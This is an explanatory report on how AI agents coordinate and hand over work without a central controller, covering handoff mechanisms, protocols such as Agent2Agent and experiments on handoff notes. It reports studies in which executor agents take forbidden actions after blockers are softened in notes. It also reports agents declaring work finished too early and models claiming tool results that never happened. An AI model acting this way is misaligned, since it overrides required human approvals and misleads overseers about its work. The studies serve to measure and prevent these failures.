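# How AI agents coordinate and hand over work without a central controller

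## What coordination without a leader means

Leaderless coordination is the process by which several AI agents complete a shared task when no single agent assigns the work, relays all the messages or makes the final decision. The agents divide the work among themselves, share what they have found, hand over unfinished work and settle who may take which action. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the ordinary example of a new employee joining a company. A personnel agent processes the hire, an IT agent provides computer access and a finance agent sets up the pay. Each department automates its own work, but the agents depend on one another.

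### Agents, messages and handoffs

An agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing actions and using tools. The agents in this report mostly run on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from the term. In an agent, the model controls the work by choosing the next step and detecting when the job is complete.

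*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the model writes a thought about the current state of the task, selects an action, receives an observation and writes its next thought. The action is usually a tool call, which is a request in a fixed, machine-readable format, for example to search a log or restart a server. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text. Words like "decide" and "plan" are therefore shorthand. Reid and colleagues use them for output that would count as planning if a person produced it, without claiming that the underlying mechanism is the same.

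A model's context window is all the text it can draw on while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The window is finite, and every thought, tool call and result takes up room in it. When it fills, the software has to drop or condense earlier text, and Zhu and colleagues warn that simple cutting can silently remove a rule that still applies. Each agent in a team normally has its own window, so if one agent spends an hour in the error logs, none of that history is available to another agent. Whatever the second agent needs to know must be sent in a message, included in a handoff or kept in a store that both can read.

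A message is content that one agent sends to another. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanges between agents, a message can contain text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The Agentic AI Foundation stresses that the protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque. The sender sees a card describing that agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan.

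A handoff transfers a task, or the responsibility for its next step, from one agent to another. An agent can also send a message without transferring responsibility. In OpenAI's development kit, a handoff is a special tool call that immediately starts the next agent and gives it the latest state of the conversation.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists further duties: keeping a view of the whole task, tracking which parts depend on which, monitoring the work and changing the plan when something fails. A team without a leader has to do all of this some other way.

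### A failed payment service

In an invented example, card payments at an online shop begin to fail, and three agents respond. The diagnosis agent reads the logs to find the cause. The repair agent can change settings and restart machines. The customer agent writes to the people whose payments failed. Nobody may restart the database until an engineer has confirmed the backup. This restriction is a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until a named authority has settled it.

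An orchestrator would be a fourth agent with the fault report, the repair plan and the blocker in one context window, and it could hold back the order to restart. Without one, the blocker has to reach the repair agent by another route, and the customer agent has to find out that the repair is waiting before it promises anyone a time. The engineer does not lead this team, since she assigns no work and has authority over only one act.

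### Four leaderless arrangements

The simplest arrangement has one active agent at a time, which passes control to the next. In OpenAI's example, a customer asks where an order is, and a triage agent hands the question to an order agent, which answers the customer itself. The agent that holds the task decides what happens next. *AgentNet* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole network on this principle. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each decision point the active agent in that network can do the work, split it or forward it to a neighbour. In the payment incident, the diagnosis agent would find the cause and hand over to the repair agent, which would later hand over to the customer agent. Customers would hear nothing until then. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes another risk, in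 which two agents hand a task back and forth, each waiting for the other to confirm, and never finish it.

Agents can instead work in parallel and message one another. Each agent chooses its next action based on the messages it has received, and none decides for the group. The customer agent could write its first notice while the diagnosis agent was still searching, then correct it once the repair agent reported the wait for the backup. In some systems, the agents work in rounds, and each reads every other agent's latest answer. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two drawbacks: *n* agents send *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round, or 6 for three agents and 90 for ten, and each round lasts until the slowest agent finishes. If the group needs a single answer, the designers have to supply a rule for reaching it. Chopra and colleagues,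 for instance, let the agents settle on the median of their proposals.

In a shared workspace, agents need not address one another. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a common datastore where they can publish entries, search them by content, and open them by address. No agent has a role or assigns work to another. Each decides what to do next from the entries it finds. The store's rules influence which entries those are, because a search returns a limited number and ranks them partly by how often later entries cite them. Mao and colleagues combine a shared log with a queue of open tasks that agents can claim. In such a workspace, the diagnosis agent would post the cause, and the blocker would be a separate entry. That entry protects the database only if the repair agent reads it before acting. Mao and colleagues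 let agents choose when to read the log, but instruct them to read it at the start, before each new subproblem, before assembling a solution, and before submitting it.

The last arrangement resembles a market. A participant announces a task, and the agents consider whether they can do it and what resources it would take, then bid for it. For example, the diagnosis agent might announce the task of finding every customer the shop charged twice, and the repair agent and the customer agent might each offer a completion time. Who decides what happens next depends on who may announce tasks and how the winner is chosen. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) classes the marketplace as decentralised, but in its version an orchestrator posts the tasks and the agents negotiate only over who takes them. A market is fully leaderless when any agent can post a task and a fixed rule, such as the earliest promised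 completion, determines the winner.

### Degrees of leaderlessness

Teams without a leader still share coordination mechanisms. A queue holds the open tasks, a lock keeps two agents from changing the same file at once, and a fixed speaking order gives every agent its turn. None of these mechanisms need be a controller. An orchestrator reads the results, forms a view of the whole and chooses a course of action, whereas a lock admits the first agent to request it, under a rule that all the agents could know in advance, without judging which agent would do the job better or whether the job is worth doing. In the system of Mao and colleagues, the first claim on a task wins, and no agent may hold more than one unfinished claim. The datastore of Qi and colleagues rejects any entry that refers to something nonexistent.

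It is harder to say whether a team has a leader when an agent must decide which tasks go into the queue. In Mao and colleagues' system, the first agent to start reserves part of the work for itself and posts complementary tasks for its peers, or explains why the work cannot be split yet. After that, any agent may add tasks. The first agent briefly has more say than the others, though if it stops too early, the next running agent takes over. Zhu and colleagues' system is more centralised. A language model draws up a full graph of tasks and dependencies, and a scheduler executes it by fixed rules. The scheduler exercises no judgement, but the team does have a leader at the start, because a single model writes the whole plan.

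Products also mix central and leaderless coordination. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which one session is the lead for its whole lifetime, creates the tasks and combines the findings. The other members can still message one another directly, and when one finishes a task, it can claim the next free one using a file lock. Nguyen and colleagues distribute the leader's duties among the agents. An agent that delegates work must still monitor it and find a replacement if the helper fails. They call this local orchestration because each agent oversees only the work it has delegated.

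Peng and colleagues express the range as a number from 0 to 1, the degree of freedom *d*. At *d* = 0 a central controller handles the entire request; at *d* = 1 a network of peers does. In between, a coordinator cuts the request into units and sends each one at random to the controller's branch or the peers' branch. Up to *d* = 0.5 the units are small and each goes to the peers with probability 2*d*. Above 0.5 the units are larger and the probability is 2*d* − 1. The peers therefore get, on average, half of the small units at *d* = 0.25 and half of the larger ones at *d* = 0.75. Their share drops from everything at exactly 0.5 to almost nothing just above it. At every intermediate setting the coordinator still splits the request and assembles the answer, so only *d* = 1 is strictly leaderless. The number is useful for controlled experiments but less so for classifying an existing system.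 For that it helps more to ask who assigns the work, whom the messages pass through and who takes the final decision, and the answers may differ.

### Why designers remove the leader, and what they lose

The most common complaint about orchestrators is congestion. Every result goes into one context window and every change of plan has to pass through one agent, so the team can be no better than that agent's reasoning, as Nguyen and colleagues argue. Mao and colleagues measured waiting time on one long programming task with four agents. Under central control, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for work it had delegated. Waiting took up 44% of all agent time, compared with 2% when the agents used a shared log and queue. The developers of the leaderless system chose this task as an illustration, so the result shows that the bottleneck can be severe but provides little evidence of how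 severe it usually is.

An orchestrator is also a single point of failure, because the whole team stops if it does. In a shared workspace, a result remains available after the agent that produced it stops. Qi and colleagues report that a group which lost one agent midway performed about as well as a group that had been one agent smaller from the start. However, every agent still depends on the datastore, so if the team has only one copy, the datastore becomes the single point of failure.

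When agents belong to different companies, there may also be no leader that all of them would accept. Yang and colleagues cite privacy and the protection of proprietary knowledge as obstacles to central control across organisations. Chopra and colleagues argue that existing orchestration frameworks work well inside one organisation but do not carry over to open networks of independently owned agents. If an outside processor handles the shop's payments with its own agent, the shop cannot simply give that agent orders. Faster orchestrators would relieve congestion, but they would not give the shop that authority.

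Without a leader, the team first loses its global view, because each agent sees only its own part of the work and the messages it receives. The customer agent can promise that payments will resume in ten minutes while the repair agent is waiting for the engineer, even though both act reasonably on the information they have. The team also loses an obvious place to check work. Nguyen and colleagues note that when delegated work is delegated again, it can become unclear who should verify a result or recover from a failure. Chopra and colleagues add that such teams may fail to detect that they have finished. People also lose some help in following and controlling the work. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) credits central orchestration with providing that help through an explicit flow of data and a coherent plan.

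An orchestrator makes oversight possible but does not guarantee it. Reid and colleagues observe that when an orchestrator divides a task poorly, all the work that follows suffers, because the agents under it generally cannot see the full task and so do not notice the mistake. Anthropic warns users of its agent teams that the lead sometimes declares the work finished before it is. Whether teams do better with or without a leader therefore has to be measured, and the results vary with the task.

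### Where the ideas come from

Most of the mechanisms come from three older fields. Distributed computing, the study of how separate machines cooperate over unreliable connections, contributes locks, queues and consensus protocols, which let machines agree on a single value even when some of them fail. Earlier multi-agent research contributes auctions, voting rules, formal commitments and the blackboard, a shared store. Qi and colleagues trace the blackboard to work from the 1960s to the 1980s, and their own datastore builds on it. The study of human teams, especially in medicine and aviation, contributes routines for handing over responsibility and for confirming that somebody has understood an instruction. All of these mechanisms need some adjustment for AI agents. Chopra and colleagues object that the classical mechanisms assume fixed preferences and shared objectives, whereas agents built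 on language models reason in free text and may serve different owners. Reid and colleagues find that failures among agents often mirror those of human teams, but they expect some to be more common among agents, because an agent will typically accept a dubious result from another agent when a person would question it.

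## Passing state from one agent to the next

Passing on the information behind the work is harder than transferring control, which is a routine software operation, because the receiving agent does not share the sender's context window.

### A transfer inside one framework

*Handoffs*, OpenAI's guide to handoff tool calls in its Agents SDK, explains that the developer lists the agents each agent may transfer to, and the model gets one tool for each. In the payment incident, the diagnosis agent would have a tool named "transfer_to_repair_agent" beside its log search tools. The model decides to transfer the same way it decides to search. A developer can hide a destination under set conditions, for instance until the diagnosis agent has named a cause. Otherwise the model chooses when to transfer and to which agent.

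The call can include a few fields that the model fills in, such as a reason and a priority. The software checks their format, passes them to a function the developer wrote, perhaps to log them, and starts the receiving agent. A later edition of OpenAI's *Handoffs* warns that these fields do not replace the receiving agent's main input, which is the conversation history. By default, the repair agent would see everything that came before the transfer, including the diagnosis agent's tool calls, their results and the transfer call itself.

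Information is lost when developers shorten this history. They may shorten it because a long history fills the window, and Zhu and colleagues point out that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes a similar filter in the testing framework of Britain's AI Security Institute and says its purpose is to keep agents from becoming confused about which tools they have. With such a filter, the repair agent would read the diagnosis agent's conclusions but not the log entries behind them. If the diagnosis agent had learned from a tool result that nobody had confirmed the backup, and had never repeated this in its own text, the filter would remove that blocker from the history. It would probably also remove any reason that the model gave only in the transfer call, since the transfer is itself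 a tool call.

OpenAI also offers an experimental setting that collapses the earlier conversation into a single message. The source code in the reference edition of OpenAI's *Handoffs* shows that this setting leaves out the items that mark a tool call as awaiting approval. The software may still enforce the approval, but the next agent will not see that it is pending unless another message mentions it. OpenAI turned the setting on by default in version 0.6.0 and off again in version 0.7.0, according to the release notes (*pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*), so a routine upgrade could change what every receiving agent sees.

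The framework's automatic checks do not carry over from one agent to the next either. OpenAI runs input checks only on the first agent in a chain and output checks only on the agent that produces the final answer, so neither would run on the repair agent in the middle. A developer who wants to protect the database has to attach a check to the restart tool itself.

Microsoft's framework uses the same basic mechanism. Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) explains that the developer declares the agents and the permitted transfers between them, and the framework adds the tool calls. Microsoft specifies that the agents connect directly, with no orchestrating agent between them. The framework differs in copying the full history to all participants, as Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* explains. The customer agent would therefore receive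 the blocker at the same time as the repair agent, but would still have to notice it among the rest of the history.

A handoff also differs from delegation. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes one tool that transfers the conversation, so the receiving agent continues directly with the user, and another that assigns a subtask and returns the result to the sender. A diagnosis agent that delegates the repair receives the result, but one that hands off the conversation has finished its part and may never run again to notice that the repair agent misread something.

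### Transfers between organisations

Docker's tool works only among agents defined in the same configuration file. Agents from different companies need a shared protocol such as Agent2Agent, which reached version 1.0 in 2026, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. The sender cannot assume that the receiving agent has seen the conversation. Tessl's *how context travels in a multi agent world* describes a Microsoft project in which agents had to pass the conversation history to specialist agents that shared no infrastructure with them and kept no memory between exchanges.

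Under the protocol, the receiving agent works on a task while the sender follows it through a fixed set of states. In Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, "submitted" means that the receiver has acknowledged the task, and "working" means that it is processing the task. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. According to Google Cloud, an agent can reject a task at the start, or later when it finds that it cannot or will not proceed. Two other states cover interruptions. "Input required" means that the agent needs more information, and "authentication required" means that it needs further credentials. Google recommended in an earlier specification that the agent attach a message with details of the missing credentials.

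Suppose a hosting company owns the repair agent. The agent accepts the shop's task and finds that restarting the database would fix the fault, but no engineer has confirmed the backup. It moves the task to "input required" and asks for confirmation. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* specifies that the shop's agents can subscribe to updates until the task ends. The customer agent can therefore learn that the repair is waiting and avoid promising a time. When an engineer confirms the backup, the task returns to "working".

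The state is only a label, however, so the accompanying message has to include the forbidden action and the name of the person who can permit it. The repair agent can also pause only if it knows about the blocker. If the shop's request omitted the blocker, the agent would restart an unprotected database while the task's state changed, accurately, from "submitted" to "working" to "completed".

### Full records, summaries, structured notes and pointers

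In any framework, a sender can pass on its work in four main forms. A full record contains every message, tool call and result. A free summary is a short account in the writer's own words, and a structured note has fixed fields, such as the files changed and the next step. A pointer is the address of a shared store where the receiver can read what it needs.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) compared the first three with no explanation. They had a coding agent begin 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source software. They interrupted it at up to three points in each task: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit following a failed test. At each of the 181 resulting interruption points, a new agent took over exactly the same files, either alone or with the full event log,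 a free-form summary, or a structured note. Three models served as successors, giving 2,172 runs.

Software used the logs to fill in some fields of the structured note, including the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model filled in the rest: its understanding of the problem, the work done, the failures, the remaining uncertainty, any changes to undo and a recommended next action.

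| Successor received | First prompt, characters | Events: Qwen / Gemma / Devstral | Solved: Qwen / Gemma / Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 99 / 49 / 175 | 46.4% / 42.5% / 34.3% |
| Files and full log | 87,000 | 41 / 21 / 73 | 52.5% / 49.2% / 49.2% |
| Files and free summary | 9,800 | 53 / 33 / 123 | 51.4% / 44.2% / 43.6% |
| Files and structured note | 10,000 | 55 / 39 / 125 | 50.8% / 43.6% / 44.8% |

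Prompt lengths and events in the table are medians, and an event is a model action or a tool result. Any account of the earlier work saved effort, because the successor did not have to repeat tests or work out why a file had changed. The full log saved the most steps. It made the first prompt about twelve times as long but cut the total text the successor processed over the task by at least half. The two kinds of note achieved similar savings, though these figures exclude the work of writing them.

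The effect on success was smaller. The full log raised the solved rate for all three models by margins unlikely to be chance, while the notes did so only for Devstral. Part of the benefit came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already passed the benchmark's official tests. When Devstral received only the files, it left the code failing those tests in 23% of these cases, compared with 2% to 7% when it also had a log or a note.

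The files-only condition also shows the weakness of a bare pointer. The code repository, a shared store, contained everything the first agent had changed, but not its reasons or failed attempts. The log would have supplied these, but KC and Budathoki did not test a pointer to it. Such a pointer keeps the first prompt short, but the successor has to decide to look and then search well. Zhu and colleagues explain that a keyword search works poorly when the query and the stored text use different words for the same thing, while a search by meaning is less precise with exact terms. A repair agent that searched by keyword for "backup" could miss an entry about an unconfirmed "snapshot".

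No form of handoff worked best on every task. On one task, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the first agent's partial fix. On another, the successor with the log and the one with the summary succeeded, but the one with the structured note failed. That note had left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and continue along an unproductive path, even though the prompt told them to treat the notes as historical evidence and check important claims.

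The three successors were small open models, and the tasks were all in programming, with a definite test of success. The saving in effort is still fairly robust, because it appeared with all three successors, in repeated runs, and when KC and Budathoki changed the model that had started the work.

### How a blocker loses its force

The coding tasks had no forbidden actions, so they don't show whether a blocker survives a handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,296 simulated office episodes. In its opening example, a company wants to send a summary to an outside party before a deadline, but the summary lacks the security approval that company policy requires. A reviewer agent with all the documents identifies the missing approval. A second agent writes a handoff note that describes the approval as a formality to complete later. A third agent,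 the executor, sees the note but not the full policy. It acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

The reviewer correctly detected the blocker in every episode, and the permissions stayed the same. Any loss therefore came from how the note presented the blocker and how the executor acted on it.

Sun and colleagues represent a blocker as *z* = (*s*, *q*, *o*, *f*). Here *s* is the stop status, *q* the unresolved prerequisite, *o* the authority that can resolve it, and *f* a permitted fallback. For the backup blocker, the values would be:

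- *s*: do not restart the payment database
- *q*: confirmation that the backup is complete
- *o*: the engineer on duty
- *f*: leave the database running and ask the engineer

Sun and colleagues scored the note and the action separately. A note counts as damaged (*D* = 1) if it no longer makes the action conditional on resolving the blocker and shows signs of weakening, such as presenting the blocker as a caveat or leaving out the fallback. The action is scored *Y* = 1 if the executor chooses a forbidden one. They also recorded whether all four fields were present, because a note can mention every fact about an approval without making clear that the approval is required before acting.

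When the note kept the blocker in its original form, no note was damaged and no executor chose a forbidden action. The researchers then had the second agent rewrite the blocker in five ways. The table shows an invented example of each, based on the backup blocker. Where Sun and colleagues tested several variants of a rewrite, the table gives the rates for the variant that damaged the most notes.

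| Rewriting | The backup blocker afterwards | Damaged notes | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | "Restart the database. Backup under review." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Absorption into a plan | "Restart at 14:00 as planned and confirm the backup along the way." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated reassurance | "Everyone agrees that a restart is low-risk." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
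| Deferral of ownership | "Repair agent to look into the backup if necessary." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Substitution of a precedent | "Last week's restart went ahead without confirmation." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The amount of damage does not predict the number of forbidden actions. Compression damaged nearly every note, but deferring ownership led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because deferral lets the executor decide whether a check is necessary, and an agent under a deadline can decide that it is not. When the shortened notes kept their fixed fields, compression damaged only 27.8% of them and led to no forbidden actions in 72 episodes.

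Sun and colleagues tested what would repair a damaged note. They gave each of 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, to two versions of the executor, for 128 runs per condition. With the notes unrepaired, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. Restoring all four fields raised recognition to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions to zero. When the researchers restored everything except the stop label, recognition was only 40.6%, and 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. When they left out any one of the other three fields instead, recognition stayed above 90% and no runs ended in a forbidden action.

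A companion test added one field at a time to freshly written notes. The stop label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0.0%, while naming the prerequisite alone cut them only to 73.4%. "Do not restart" leaves less to interpret than "the backup is unconfirmed", which an executor may well treat as one consideration among several.

The full repair added missing facts and also replaced the note's recommended action with the safe fallback. Forbidden actions stayed at zero even when the researchers withheld the fallback and left the old recommendation in place, so much of the effect must have come from the other fields.

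Sun and colleagues also tried changing the executor's instructions without correcting the damaged notes. A prompt to check any visible authorisation before acting cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter prompts, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each cut them to 0.0%. Yet 95.3% of the notes remained damaged. In the payment incident, such a check might stop the repair agent from restarting the database, but the customer agent, reading the same note without a check, could still tell customers that a restart was minutes away. An evaluation of only the repair agent's final action would not detect that false update.

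These percentages do not estimate how often blockers fail in ordinary use. The experiment deliberately induced the rewriting, in synthetic tasks with fixed permissions and a finite list of actions. Its standard instructions also told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which gives the wording more influence than it might have over an agent free to look further. In the multi-step compression tests, a single model response simulated the whole sequence of notes, without a real chain of agents.

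Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, including the undamaged controls, the share of damaged notes ranged from 16.2% to 70.4% for the six main configurations, and the share of forbidden actions ranged from zero to 58.3%. The finding that rewriting damages notes is more certain than any particular rate. Five other models judged 240 notes without knowing which condition had produced them. They found damage in 90% of the rewritten or partly repaired notes and in 2% of those meant to preserve the blocker. Their verdicts matched the automatic scoring well overall, but much less well on whether a note named the right authority.

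### Summaries of summaries

In Sun and colleagues' tasks, an agent had already found the important fact before the handoff. But agents often have to hand over a problem they do not yet understand. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this with 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the agents had to discover. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only after a further move and with the dials set correctly. An agent sees only the lamps change and the attempt end, and has to infer the rest.

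An agent plays a world in "lives". Each life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a fatal rule, and is scored from 0 to 5. The next life has the same rules but a different starting position, so a list of moves that worked in one life is useless in the next. For every world, a designer wrote a note of at most 300 characters containing the complete rules. These notes were enough for one of the weaker models in the study to reach the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without them.

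Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of at most 300 characters from the agent before it. All six models did worse in the chain. By the eighth life, the chains performed about as well as the single agent had after roughly four lives, or fewer for two of the models. The chains lost between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from its experience.

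The chain differs from the single agent in three respects. A fresh agent plays each life, a short note replaces the history, and each writer after the first works from the previous note instead of the earlier lives. Liu separated these with two further chains. In one, every new agent received the complete record of earlier lives and no note. In the other, every agent played from a 300-character note, but the agent writing that note could first read the complete record. Let *M* be the average score of the single agent with memory, *F* that of the chain passing the full record, *C* that of the chain whose writers read the full record, and *R* that of the ordinary chain. All are averages over lives five to eight. The total loss then splits into

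*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

The terms on the right are the losses from changing the agent, compressing once and compressing repeatedly. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol's loss was largest, the agent present for the events scored 4.24, and a fresh agent with the full record did as well, at 4.29. The score fell to 3.47 after one compression and 1.65 after repeated compression. Of the total loss of 2.59 points, changing the agent accounted for −0.05, one compression for 0.82 and repeated compression for 1.82. Letting the writer read the record recovered 70% of the loss without making the note any longer.

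The same change recovered 82% of GPT-6 Astra's loss on its ten worst worlds. It recovered only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which lost about as much from a single compression as from repeated compression. Choosing worlds for their large losses probably makes the effect look bigger than it usually is. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol had a smaller average loss of 0.64 points, and the change recovered 0.39 points, or about 61%.

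Liu attributes the result to agents leaving out of their notes what they don't recognise as important. A rule that takes several lives to discover begins as scattered observations. The agent that makes the first observation doesn't know that it matters and doesn't record it, so a later agent that makes the second has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the shop's payments fail only when a nightly report runs while one bank responds slowly. If the first agent sees the report running and the next sees the slow bank, someone must read both records together to find the cause.

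The contents of the notes fit this explanation. In GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chains, a correct fact in one note carried over to the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. The chain did almost as well as the model's single agent on worlds that the single agent solved within two lives.

Liu asked writers to revise the inherited note, to mark what they had verified, and to keep a ledger of confirmed, excluded and open questions, but none of these requests recovered much. Giving writers more space helped. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the ordinary chain rose from 1.65 with 300 characters to 3.83 with 1,500, probably because the longer notes had room for unexplained observations. The score did not rise further with 3,000 characters.

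This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that fixed fields keep a blocker from being lost in a handover. A field for the stop status helps an agent pass on a restriction it has already identified, but a field for open questions cannot help agents pass on a pattern that none of them has yet had enough evidence to see.

Liu's worlds are synthetic and small enough for a writer to read the whole record at once. On a job that lasts weeks, the record may not fit in any context window, so the writer would have to search it or read it in parts. The experiment does not test how much of the benefit would remain in that case. The case for keeping the record is still strong. Zhu and colleagues note that errors in a condensed history are silent, that later work builds on them, and that nobody can correct them once the original is gone.

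### What a handoff note should contain

A good handoff note begins with the blocker, written as an explicit stop label that names the forbidden action. Sun and colleagues' results support using this label, which had the largest effect of any single field. The prerequisite, the authority and the fallback should follow. The evidence that these three fields prevent forbidden actions is weaker, because executors behaved safely when any one of them was missing. But the receiver needs the prerequisite and the authority to find out how to lift the restriction, and the fallback to know what it may do in the meantime.

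The next part of the handoff is the state of the work, including what has changed, the last test and its exact result. KC and Budathoki found that these details save the next agent from repeating work and help it leave a finished solution alone. Failed attempts and remaining doubts belong there too. Software should copy the test results and changed files directly from the logs, because a model that paraphrases them can leave out a crucial command.

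The note should also say where to find the full record. The next writer should work from that record instead of the previous note, because Liu found that repeated compression causes most of the loss for the stronger models. If nobody can keep the record, the best substitute Liu found is a longer note with raw observations.

For the payment incident, such a note might read:

> Do not restart the payment database until the engineer on duty confirms that last night's backup is complete. Only she can confirm this, so ask her and leave the database running until she does. The only change so far has been to raise the connection limit from 100 to 200. The last test, a trial payment at 14:05, failed by timing out after 30 seconds. Failures come in bursts of about a minute, and we don't know why. The full record is in entries 1 to 212 of the incident log.

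The receiver should treat different lines of the note differently. It can rerun the trial payment, and it can discard the diagnosis agent's theory if the evidence contradicts it. It should check whether the engineer has confirmed the backup, but not decide for itself that the confirmation is unnecessary. The authorisation checks in Sun and colleagues' experiment worked even with damaged notes, so a team should use such checks in addition to a complete note.

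Developers can also have software refuse an incomplete note. In Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, the receiving agent validates the required fields before it accepts the task. Those fields are a task description, a context summary, the sender's identity, a confidence level, the reason for the handoff, the expected output format and a time limit. No field is reserved for blockers, so a restriction would most likely go in the context summary, where a writer can easily turn it into a caveat. Adding the four fields would let the software reject a note that left them blank, but it would not show whether the receiving agent had understood them.

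## Confirming that an instruction was understood

Even when a note is complete, the sender needs a reply to learn how the receiver understood it. Pilots, naval crews and hospital teams have a routine for this, in which the receiver restates the instruction and the sender checks the restatement.

### The confirmation loop

In a confirmation loop, the sender gives an instruction, the receiver reads it back, and the sender confirms or corrects the read-back. *Flexible knowledge repertoires* (Jacobsson, Hargestam and colleagues, 2012) explains that emergency medicine adapted the routine from the military, and describes it as a leader's tool. The leader addresses one team member, who has to respond, and the leader then closes the loop. But the routine doesn't depend on rank. In a leaderless team, whichever agent sends an instruction can check the read-back, and the roles can reverse with the next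 message.

Suppose the diagnosis agent asks the repair agent to raise the payment database's connection limit to 200 without restarting the database. The repair agent answers that it will set the limit to 200 and leave the database running, and that it expects the timeouts to stop. The repair agent changes the setting only after the diagnosis agent has compared this answer with what it meant and confirmed it. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* (Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues, 2024) allows for up to five steps in such an exchange, because it also counts the report that the task is complete and the reply to that report.

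| Error | In the payment incident | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | The instruction never reaches the repair agent | No read-back arrives before the sender's deadline |
| Misheard value | The repair agent reads 200 as 2,000 | The sender compares the number in the read-back with its own |
| Wrong addressee | The instruction reaches an agent that looks after another database | The read-back names the receiver and the database |
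| Misunderstood purpose | The repair agent thinks any way of ending the timeouts will do, including a restart | The read-back gives the aim and the next action in the receiver's own words |

Repeating an instruction word for word can expose a wrong number but not a misunderstood purpose. The repair agent could repeat its instruction correctly and still restart the database when the new limit doesn't help. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may invent details to fill gaps in an ambiguous message, or mistake a prohibition for an order. A useful read-back therefore includes what the receiver will do next and what it will leave alone. Between agents, the easiest read-back to check is the exact tool call the receiver intends to make, because ordinary software can compare its values with those in the instruction.

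Reading an instruction back checks whether the receiver's understanding matches the sender's, but not whether either is correct. If the diagnosis agent has identified the wrong database, it will confirm an accurate read-back and the repair agent will change that database.

### Received, understood, accepted and done

An agent that receives an instruction may not understand it, may understand but decline it, or may accept it and then fail to carry it out. A sender that does not distinguish between these cases will rely on work that no agent is doing.

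A bare "OK" proves only that something arrived. The repair agent could send it after reading 200 as 2,000, or after receiving a message that broke off before the words "without restarting". If the "OK" does not include an identifier, the sender cannot tell which message it answers. According to the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, whose account is summarised in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), a statement counts as established only when the listener has given enough evidence of acceptance for the purpose at hand. An "OK" is enough when the diagnosis agent announces that it is starting on the logs, but an order about the payment database calls for a read-back.

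A correct read-back shows that an agent understood an instruction, but it doesn't commit the agent to carrying it out. The repair agent may restate the instruction correctly and add that it lacks the permission to carry it out. *GenCoord* (2026) describes a protocol that separates acceptance from discussion. Two agents can discuss their work in ordinary language, but saying "sounds good" there doesn't count as acceptance. One agent has to enclose the proposed task lists in a special marker, and the other has to accept that proposal with a marker of its own or submit a matching proposal.

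An agent's own report that it has finished is weak evidence too. *PCM* (2026) points out that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. A digital signature does not help, because it proves only who sent the claim. Under the protocol in *PCM*, a message therefore carries signed log records supporting its claims. Those records have to describe the action itself. Someone's approval of a call named "refund approved" proves little if the call only read a file. In the payment incident, the diagnosis agent can check the work by reading the connection limit from the database.

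The Agent2Agent task states cover receipt, progress, refusal and completion. None of them means that the receiver has understood the task, so agents that need evidence of understanding have to exchange it in their messages.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often problems go unnoticed when a message arrives readable but damaged. They ran teams of agents on 100 tasks, including web administration, programming and office work, using three models and three ways of connecting the agents. Their software intercepted messages between agents, then withheld, delayed or replayed them, removed required parts, or changed the content. It successfully interfered in 15,882 runs, 80.2% of which failed.

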